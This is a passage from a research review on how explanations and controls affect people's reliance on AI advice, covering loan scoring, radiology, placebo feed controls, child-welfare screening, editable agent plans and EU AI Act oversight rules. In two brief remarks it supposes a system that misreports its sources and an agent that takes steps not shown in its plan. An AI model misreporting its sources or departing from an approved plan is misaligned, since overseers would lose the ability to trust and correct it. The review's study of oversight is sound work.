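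None of the explanations changed accuracy. Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow the AI more as the wording became more persuasive, but only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly. The effect tapered off with the most extreme ones, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. When the researchers examined why greater reliance hadn't improved accuracy, they found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it shows the same pattern as the officer's table, with people following more of both the good and the bad advice.

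GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and expected similar results, but they didn't test those explanations on people.

### Experiments with a gain

Other experiments did find that explanations improved decisions, but not always by helping people notice errors. In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. A language model advised them based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). The effect was significant only on the preregistered one-sided test.

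With explanations, people followed right advice in 74.6% of cases instead of 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases instead of 40.0%, a difference that could be chance. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, the gain outweighed any loss:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points.

The explanations seem to have helped because the AI was more accurate than the participants. Participants would have done even better by copying it every time. No group got more than 66.9% of its decisions right, and when participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to replace a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

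The experiment also tested a different sort of transparency by showing some participants what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. Participants followed the overall advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement didn't predict whether the advice was right. When the conclusions disagreed, participants ignored the warning. Results like these will become easier to obtain without showing that people can supervise the model, because as models get better than people at more tasks, anything that makes people follow their advice more often will raise accuracy.

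Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, provide much stronger evidence that explanations help. They tested professionals on realistic tasks. Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists each looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score, and half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and sound items.

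| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers with heatmaps relied on the AI more appropriately, following more of its right predictions and overruling more of its wrong ones. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone. The workers also took no longer with heatmaps, at about five seconds an image.

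The radiologists' result looks similar in the top row but has a different cause. With heatmaps, they improved by following the AI more often when it was right, but they also overruled fewer of its mistakes. They found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps (90.4%), so the improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. This still helps patients, since a false alarm can send a healthy person for more tests. But the result doesn't support using heatmaps as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

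Cohen and colleagues also found a case where explanations helped people both follow right advice and correct wrong advice. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, and those who also read an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%. Those who read the explanation followed more of the right advice (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the errors (47.5% against 27.5%). Each group had only 20 people, and even those who read explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors. Still, the gain is large, and it came from the kind of explanation that had not helped with the visual puzzles.

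### Whether people can check the answer

To account for these differences, Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Understanding how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. They expect most explanations to fail because, in most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

This account fits the factory well. The workers had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting. A heatmap told them where to look, and a glance at both pictures showed whether a component was missing. The radiologists could look at the highlighted area too, but had no such reference, and whether a shadow is a lesion remains a matter of judgement. With the LSAT questions, everything a reader needs is on the page, and an argument in words can be followed step by step against the text. A verbal account of a visual pattern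 is harder to compare with the picture. (Cohen and colleagues used different language models for the two tasks, so the quality of the explanations may also have differed.)

Loan decisions are among the cases where explanations help least. Feature attributions let a loan officer verify an input, such as a missed payment, but not the AI's answer, because nothing available at the time of the decision can show whether the applicant will repay.

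Checking also has to be worth the trouble. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work Raees and Papangelis discuss, treat overreliance as a matter of costs and benefits. People take more care over advice about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet, because a mistake would cost them more. Put roughly, checking pays if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is what a mistake would cost and *c* is what the check costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs an officer an hour of extra work, one score in five is wrong, and a check that would catch the error takes 15 minutes. Checking saves 12 minutes on average, so the officer doesn't bother. An explanation that points straight to the doubtful record might cut the check to five minutes, and then it pays.

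But an explanation can also change the officer's estimate of *p*. If it sounds so competent that the officer expects only one score in twenty to be wrong, the officer will expect checking to save just three minutes and will skip the check, even though the explanation has shortened it to five minutes.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found signs of both effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their experiment, 200 people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model, and about half saw feature attributions. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. But they also thought the system was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong advice. There were no comparable effects when the advice was right. The researchers varied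 only the explanations and measured the beliefs with a questionnaire, so the links between beliefs and behaviour are correlations. The model was right 98% of the time on unaltered inputs, so the researchers altered some inputs to produce errors that people could spot, and real errors might be harder to notice.

If verification matters most, showing people the evidence may help more than explaining the output. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to fact-check. An AI system judged each claim true or false, and participants could open the two documents it had used without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some participants read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and some saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

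The kind of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. Across all groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They reported relying on the documents more than on anything else, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind a link to another site, and far fewer people looked at it.

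These results are consistent with the verification account but don't establish it, because every participant had access to the documents. A group without access would have shown whether the documents were the reason people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to open all the documents. 83% of people without an explanation did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. Some evidently read the explanation instead of the documents. This saved them time and did no harm here, but it would be risky with a system that misreports its sources.

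### Expertise and feedback

The medical evidence doesn't consistently show that explanations help experts more than novices, even though experts can check things that novices can't. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts, and another in which the experts who found explanations useful performed worse. Two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice.

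Skill relative to the AI may matter more than professional standing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). They give the example of an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, explanations give most people the least help on tasks they do poorly, which is where they need it most.

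People may also need to learn whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions in which participants never learned the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included groups that received this feedback. People given explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). The estimate for people given both was positive (*g* = 0.30), though the true effect could still be zero.

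The idea is plausible, since an officer who learns how past cases turned out can discover which explanations accompany bad scores. But the evidence is thin. It comes from comparing 24 results with 148 others across experiments, none of which deliberately varied feedback. A later result also counts against a simple version of the idea. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still brought no gain. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, or the explanations may have contained nothing that distinguished good predictions from bad ones.

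A bank would struggle to provide such feedback in any case. It takes years to learn whether someone repays, and an officer who wrongly follows the model's advice to refuse a loan never finds out. In the factory, testing the product can reveal an inspector's mistakes.

### Making people think first

If people overrely on AI because they don't stop to think, designers can add a step that makes them think. Buçinca and colleagues used "cognitive forcing" for this purpose. In the version Warren and colleagues describe, users have to give their own answer before they see the AI's. For example, a loan officer would read the file and record a decision before seeing the AI's score.

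Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few measures that improved reliance, and Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces overreliance but requires more effort. Asking people to answer first can't be enough, though. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did so, usually just to make the measurements possible, and their results were still mixed. Participants in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment also answered first, and the explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

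Forcing may also replace one kind of mistake with another. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. That is good if confident people are usually right, but bad if they have just become attached to their first answer. In the 200-loan example, suppose forcing raises the officer's RSR from 60% to 80% but lowers RAIR from 70% to 60%. The officer then keeps four more correct decisions when the model is wrong but rejects four more of the model's corrections, so accuracy doesn't change.

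The method therefore suits tasks where people can recognise a wrong answer and where accepting one does more harm than rejecting a right one. It suits the used-car task poorly, because most of the harm there came from participants overriding good advice. It also adds time to every decision, including the many that didn't need more thought, and an inspector who spends five seconds on an image can't write down a considered judgement first.

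### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, is more radical. The system would give the evidence for and against each option and leave the person to decide, without recommending one. For the applicant who scored 1.2, the officer might see that three years in the job and an income of €35,000 count towards approval and that the missed payment counts against it. The Danish psychologists who tried out a treatment model saw something similar, but alongside the model's predictions.

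The approach is attractive because an officer can't defer to a recommendation that the system doesn't make. People can still defer to the evidence, though, and somebody has to select it. Warren and colleagues' participants tended to believe documents that contained statistics, although they didn't know where the documents came from. A language model could supply impressive figures for either side of any question. The approach also adds less than it may seem to when there are only two options. Evidence for approval is evidence against refusal, so the officer's two lists would be the feature attributions sorted by sign. The approach is more useful to a doctor with six possible diagnoses, who might otherwise consider only the system's first choice.

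Warren and colleagues' experiment supports the premise that people will use evidence if it is easy to reach, but it doesn't test evaluative AI, because participants also saw a verdict. The puzzle experiments show that withholding the answer could lead to more mistakes. People solved about a quarter of the hard puzzles alone and more than half once they saw the AI's choice, and there is little reason to think that lists of evidence would have helped as much. Evaluative AI makes most sense when the person is at least as good a judge as the system. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining the two also works best in that situation.

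Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of the opposite policy, in which software decides when to rely on the AI. The software accepts the AI's answer when the AI rates it much more probable than the next best, and leaves close cases to the person. With this policy, the people who had seen probabilities would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles instead of 60.5%. The policy doesn't require anyone to interpret an explanation, but it depends on the AI's top two probabilities being close when its answer is wrong. It would have corrected 31% of the AI's errors, while the same people corrected 37.5% when they made every decision themselves.

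## Control over what a system does

Control is the power to change what a system does or to override its output. Letting software decide when to accept an AI's answer may produce more correct decisions, but it leaves a loan officer with less control. Control takes several forms, and a person can have one without the others.

| What the person can change | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One output (override) | Can approve someone the model would refuse, if the bank allows it | Can't |
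| The inputs | Can correct a wrong payment record | Can supply documents or ask for a correction |
| The model's later behaviour (correction) | Can report a fault, but developers decide what to do about it | Can't |
| Whether to use the system at all | Usually can't, because managers decide | Can only go to another bank |

Overriding a decision and correcting the model differ most when a fault repeats. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 30 self-employed applicants a year, and the officer notices and reverses 20 of these mistakes. The other 10 applicants go without loans, and the officer has to catch the same mistakes again the next year. If the developers correct the model, the officer no longer has to catch them. But a bad correction can harm everyone the model scores afterwards, rather than just the one applicant affected by a bad override.

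Actual control depends on the system and the organisation that runs it. Felt control is a person's impression of having it, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. An officer who has never heard of the override button has control without feeling it. An officer whose overrides a manager quietly reverses every evening feels in control without being so. (The related sense of agency has its own measures, which belong with the discussion of agency.)

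### What an explanation adds to a control

In *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, Adenuga and Dodge (2023) list four things that determine how much control a person has: whether relevant actions exist, how those actions relate to the outcome, whether the person can predict their effects, and whether the person can trace what caused an outcome. An explanation can help a person predict effects and trace causes, but it can't create an action or make an ineffective one work.

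For the refused applicant, the list of shares points the officer to the missed payment as the record worth checking. This helps an officer who can correct records, but if the bank has locked the records, the officer gets the same information and cannot act on it.

Adenuga and Dodge conjecture, without data, that the first few controls added to a system help people and later ones overwhelm them. They also point out that giving one group control can disadvantage another. They imagine a ride-hailing service that lets drivers veto passengers, and ask why the service should explain a veto to a passenger who has no satisfactory way to respond. Similarly, letting loan officers override a model can help an applicant with a bad score, but it can also let a prejudiced officer refuse someone the model would have approved.

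### Explanatory debugging

In explanatory debugging, the system shows the reasons for its prediction, and the user changes the model by correcting them. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested this approach in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) with EluciDebug, a prototype email program that sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each word as separate evidence. For each folder it calculates

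score = folder's share of the sorted messages × P(first word) × P(second word) × …

and chooses the folder with the higher score. The probability of a word in a folder is

P(word) = (*v* + *n*) ÷ (*V* + *N*),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's messages and *N* is the total for all the words the model uses. The extra count *v*, normally 1, prevents a word the model hasn't yet seen in a folder from having a probability of zero, and *V* is the sum of these extra counts. Users correct the model by changing *v*.

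Suppose the model uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs four times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 4) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.10 for hockey and (1 + 0) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.02 for baseball, so each appearance of "Stanley" multiplies the odds of hockey by five. If the user raises the word's extra count for hockey from 1 to 6, its hockey probability becomes (6 + 4) ÷ (15 + 40) ≈ 0.18, and each appearance multiplies the odds by about nine.

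Users don't see these formulas. They work in a cycle:

1. The program shows its prediction and its confidence. A panel displays the words that counted, with the most influential in the largest type, and the sizes of the two folders.
2. The user drags a word's bar up or down, adds or removes a word, or simply moves the message to the right folder.
3. The model recalculates at once. Arrows show where its confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed.
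4. If the change made things worse, the user can undo it.

As users sort more messages, the program also rescales their extra counts so that new data don't drown out their corrections.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier had learned from only ten messages, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only sort messages. The table gives accuracy as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a folder contains messages that don't belong there or lacks ones that do.

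| Average result | Sorting only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by the participant | 182 | 47 |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gain in F1 per action, in percentage points | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Final F1 if the model uses every word in the sorted messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the model works (maximum 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with the full program improved their classifiers about twice as much per action, and their final classifiers were more accurate. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the sorted messages instead of a short list, the full-program group still gained more per action (0.97 points against 0.65), but the group that could only sort messages had more accurate final classifiers. That group had supplied nearly four times as many examples, and a model with a large vocabulary could make better use of them.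 Explanatory debugging therefore helps most when examples are scarce or hard to get. It also needs a model simple enough for people to read and edit, and such a model can be less accurate.

The results on understanding are weaker than they look. Only people in the full-program group had a list of important words in front of them during the test. Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, although the program's explanation panel covered it. The correlation between understanding and final F1 was 0.28, so the two shared only about 8% of their variation. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing the reasons from the effect of being able to edit them, because participants got both or neither.

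The method suits email because the user decides what counts as correct. If an engineer wants a colleague's messages about hockey in the sports folder, then that is the right folder. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers to always honour users' feedback. This would be risky at a bank, because whether applicants repay doesn't depend on what the loan officer wants. An officer who tells the model to care less about missed payments may be right or may just feel sympathy for applicants, and one who tells it to distrust certain postcodes could make it discriminate. The bank would do better to test such corrections on past loans before applying them to the model.

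### Explanations with and without feedback

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), studied explanations and feedback separately, whereas EluciDebug had combined them. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, again with emails about hockey and baseball. The first used a weak classifier that was right 76.5% of the time, and the second used a strong one that was right 94.4% of the time. Half the participants saw the three words that mattered most to each prediction. The feedback also varied. Some participants gave none, some marked each prediction as right or wrong, and some told the model which three words it should use.

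With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to trust or use it, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effects. Of those who saw explanations, 81% thought the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't. These shares don't fit the overall figure of 40% that the paper also gives, but the direction is clear. With the strong model, 80% of people who saw explanations thought it was good enough, compared with 65% of those who didn't. Explanations therefore seem to have made people judge the weak model more harshly and the strong one more favorably, which is roughly what supporters of appropriate trust want.

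Smith-Renner and colleagues found that, with the weak model, seeing explanations and being unable to give feedback each increased frustration, so people who experienced both were the most frustrated. The researchers had expected explanations to be especially frustrating for people who couldn't respond to them, but explanations increased frustration about as much among people who could. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the model's mistakes. With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback changed frustration. However, trust was lower among people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words than among people who got neither explanations nor feedback.

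Explanations also made almost no difference to how much either kind of feedback improved the weak model. When the researchers applied the feedback after the first experiment, the suggested words raised the model's accuracy to 86.2% and the right-or-wrong marks raised it to 83.6%. The small effect of explanations counts against the idea that people need them to use controls well, at least for a task this easy. Participants already knew which words go with hockey, but a loan officer is less likely to know which of three hundred inputs caused a neural network's error.

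The software told participants that it would apply their feedback after the first 20 emails, but it never did so during the study. The drop in frustration therefore came from the opportunity to give feedback, or from the hope that it would work. Many participants who gave no feedback also expected the model to improve. Among the 60 of them who used the weak model, 53% thought it would now correctly sort an email it had got wrong before. A designer who gives users no way to correct a model may therefore need to tell them that it isn't learning from its mistakes.

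### Forecasts that people may adjust

Even a little real control can make people much more willing to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well high school students had done on a maths test, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants knew that a statistical model could make the same predictions with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. They had to choose between its forecasts and their own.

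In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model if they couldn't change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% if they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts. The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
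|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Being able to adjust the model's forecasts by two percentiles was nearly as attractive as being able to adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles can do little about a typical error of 17.5. People who chose the model also used only about half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. A further experiment found a similar effect when the forecasts came from another person, so people's desire for a say isn't limited to forecasts made by algorithms.

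The third study, with 818 people, measured how adjustments affected accuracy. In its second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who could adjust it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. People had chosen among these methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the participants had no information that the model lacked, and more freedom to adjust its forecasts mostly let them make those forecasts worse. An officer who has spoken to an applicant may have information that the model lacks, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy in such cases.

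A limit on adjustments also determines which decisions a person can change. If the bank let officers move any score by up to 0.1, they could change the result only for applicants within 0.1 of the threshold of 1.5. They could raise the score of the applicant at 1.2 to 1.3 at most, and the bank would still refuse the loan. The officers might be happier with the model, but they would have no control over this decision, even if they had good reasons to change it.

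### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, tested whether people would be satisfied with social media controls that had no effect. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feeds when they had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One setting was a slider that supposedly chose posts by popularity but instead shuffled them. When the results didn't match their expectations, users often blamed themselves.

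Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), again including Kristen Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no setting. In 2018, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the later experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, and the true difference could easily be zero.

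One possible reason is that only 28% of the people who had the fake slider used it. But in follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people used it in 60% of the sessions that offered it, and the effect was still small. In the main experiment, having a setting on the screen, clicking something, or seeing the feed in random order didn't by itself make people more satisfied. Using a slider seemed to help slightly by making people feel more in control. With the fake slider, the estimated chance of scoring high on felt control rose from 8% to 12%. Sixty seconds is a short time, though, and most participants browsed posts on topics they had picked from a list instead of their own feeds, so they may not have cared much what appeared.

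Together, the two studies show that a useless control can make people feel better, but they don't show that the effect is usually large. Even a small effect is a problem for researchers who evaluate controls by asking people how satisfied they are. These researchers need a fake version for comparison, like the empty explanations in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app, and should also check whether people achieved what they were trying to do. F1 provides that check for EluciDebug, since a placebo would not have improved the classifier.

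Adenuga and Dodge think fake controls may be acceptable when little is at stake and people also have real controls, for instance in games. They mention pedestrian crossing buttons and door-close buttons in lifts, some of which do nothing. Hsu and colleagues consider fake settings on social media rarely ethical, because people use their feeds for many purposes, including news. As an exception, they suggest a platform might ignore requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, on the grounds that the user would endorse the deception.

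The harm done by a control that doesn't work depends largely on what people would have done if they had known. Someone who presses a lift button that does nothing loses a second or two. But if the bank's refusal letter includes a "request a review" link and nobody reads the requests, the applicant may wait for weeks instead of trying another bank or complaining to a regulator. The link deceives the applicant about a real choice, even if it raises satisfaction with the bank. Users' habit of blaming themselves makes this worse, because people who think they misused a control are less likely to discover that it never worked.

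A setting can also deceive users without being completely fake. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook setting that appeared to restrict data to "Friends Only", though the company still shared it with apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Many other settings, such as "See fewer posts like this", are so vague that users can't tell whether they work. EluciDebug's arrows are a simple remedy because they show users what each correction changed.

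### Overriding scores in child-welfare screening

All these experiments gave people controls for an hour or less. In child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, deciding whether to override a model is part of the job. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that uses government records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

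For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers paid attention to the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score misjudged the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

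This is some of the best evidence that people can use an override well, because the decisions were real and the errors unplanned. The workers had no explanation of the score, but they could judge the case partly on other information, including what the caller said. The result doesn't show that they would notice every kind of fault. If a model repeated a prejudice found in the case records, for example, its score might match the workers' own view of a family. The study also measured errors against the recalculated score, which doesn't show what would have happened to the child.

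The power to override also depends on the employer. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers who used the tool. The workers drew on case details that the model didn't capture, but they also felt organisational pressure over how they used the score. They knew that the model predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years, whereas they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now. A worker can therefore have good reason to disagree with a score even when it predicts removal accurately.

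A better explanation of the score might help a worker persuade a supervisor, which would make the existing control easier to use, but it wouldn't remove the pressure or change the target. Mansi and colleagues use child-welfare screening to illustrate how their catalogue of actions could guide an evaluation. In their example, developers might expect an explanation to change which cases workers investigate, then find that workers mainly want it to help them consult colleagues and share their reasons. Families have no control over the score and depend on the worker's discretion and the supervisor's approval.

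### Editing an agent's plan

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for a flight, filling in a form and paying. If people see an explanation only after the agent has paid, it may be too late to change anything. A plan shows them the planned steps while they can still stop the agent. If they can edit the plan, it works as both an explanation and a control, much like EluciDebug's list of words.

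*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied, with 248 participants, what happens when users take part in the planning or execution stage of an agent built on a large language model. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The agents did well when the plan was good and users stepped in during execution where necessary. But users readily trusted plans that sounded plausible and were wrong.

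Letting people edit a plan doesn't help much if they can't see what is wrong with it. A plan to pay a bill may have sensible steps in a sensible order and still name the wrong account. Checking the steps as the agent carries them out can reveal mistakes like this, because the user sees the actual account number and amount. But this takes more time, and someone who has to approve every trivial step may stop reading. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. If a bank's agent collects documents, checks them and sends a decision letter, the officer might let it collect the documents alone but insist on approving the letter.

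The study used a simulation, so nobody could lose real money, and its agents date from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents probably write better plans with fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to find because users have less reason to expect them. An editable plan also gives control only if the agent follows it. A short plan can leave many actions unstated, and an agent that meets an obstacle may take steps the user never saw in the plan. A record of what the agent did lets the user find such departures, though often only after they have happened.

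### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law requires some of these controls. Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
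- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These rules were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

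Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and an overseer may need explanations to interpret an output or notice a fault. It doesn't require that the overseer be able to retrain the model or correct its later behaviour. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That authority matters if employers discourage overrides. When a bank's system refuses a loan, the loan officer may be able to reverse the refusal, but Article 14 doesn't give the applicant any way to get it reversed.

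## Agency, felt and real

Agency is the capacity to pursue one's own ends through one's own choices. Adenuga and Dodge, drawing on the psychologist Albert Bandura, describe it as a process in which a person thinks ahead about what an action would achieve, takes it and then observes the outcome. For example, the refused applicant might expect the bank to approve a new application once the missed payment is off the record, then dispute the record, apply again and see what the bank decides.

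People can have a lot of control over a system without getting any closer to their goals. A bank could let applicants choose how often it updates their scores and which of their accounts it reads first, and they might still have no way to get a loan. People can also exercise agency without any control over the system. For example, a refused applicant can go to another bank. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) describes an insurer that rejects someone because of an existing illness. That person can't change the illness or the decision, but knowing the reason lets them look for other insurance or vote for changes to the healthcare system.

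People may also care how they reach a goal. Adenuga and Dodge discuss a cartoon by Rube Goldberg in which a machine wipes a diner's mouth whenever the diner raises a spoon. The diner ends up as clean as with an ordinary napkin, but can't decide when or how to wipe. Adding a button would let the diner choose when to wipe, but not how.

An explanation can improve a person's forethought, so that they pick an action more likely to work. Adenuga and Dodge call this one of several possible first steps towards agency. They recommend combining explanations with controls for people who would rather learn by tinkering, which means changing something and watching what happens.

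Adenuga and Dodge also point out that there is no direct measure of how much agency a person actually had. Self-reports measure only the agency people think they had. Researchers could get closer by asking applicants what they want, then checking a year later whether they got it. This measure would still be imperfect, because some applicants succeed by luck and others choose well and fail.

### How researchers measure the feeling

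The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an outcome, and it may not match the facts. Gamblers bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe two ways to measure this feeling, one of which is a questionnaire that asks people afterwards whether they felt in control or caused what happened.

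The other method uses intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people act voluntarily and cause something, they perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. If a tone sounds 500 milliseconds after someone presses a key, they might estimate the gap at 450 milliseconds. When the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer than it was. Researchers can therefore ask people to estimate the gap, without mentioning agency, and treat an underestimate as a sign that they felt they had caused the tone.

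The two measures can disagree because intentional binding reflects a feeling people have during the action, before they think about it, whereas a questionnaire records a judgement they make afterwards. They can base that judgement on what they know or what someone has told them. In experiments by Obhi and Hall that Didion and colleagues describe, two people pressed buttons to produce a tone, one starting and the other following. Both showed intentional binding, but only the one who started reported causing the tone. When the partner was a computer, the researchers didn't find the same binding, but participants still reported causing the tone if someone told them they had.

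Measures of agency sometimes agree. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues had people navigate an aircraft in a flight simulator at different levels of automation. As automation increased, participants had less actual control, perceived longer gaps between their actions and the effects, and rated their own agency lower. This matters to designers because operators who don't feel in charge of a system may refuse to use it, even if it is reliable and useful, according to the 2022 review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*.

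### What recent experiments tested

Didion and colleagues studied what people feel when a computer acts on their instructions. In their first experiment, participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. A computer voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. The 35 participants included in the analysis underestimated the gap between the key press and the beep, but overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. By this measure, they felt they had caused the beep but not the square's movement.

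The second experiment, with data from 47 people, turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and the computer repeated it aloud before the ghost moved. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The estimates were about 42 milliseconds too short for the gap between key press and voice, and about 31 too long for the gap between voice and movement. (These figures come from a regression that adjusts for the real length of each gap, so they are better evidence that one gap felt shorter than the other than that either differed from real time.)

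Choosing the direction made no significant difference to these estimates, but it made a large difference to the questionnaire answers. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer chose. The questionnaire therefore detected a real difference in what people had decided that intentional binding missed. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions should prompt them to reflect, since the feeling won't arise by itself. They are careful not to extend this to tasks with serious consequences. The experiments also included no explanations of why the computer did anything.

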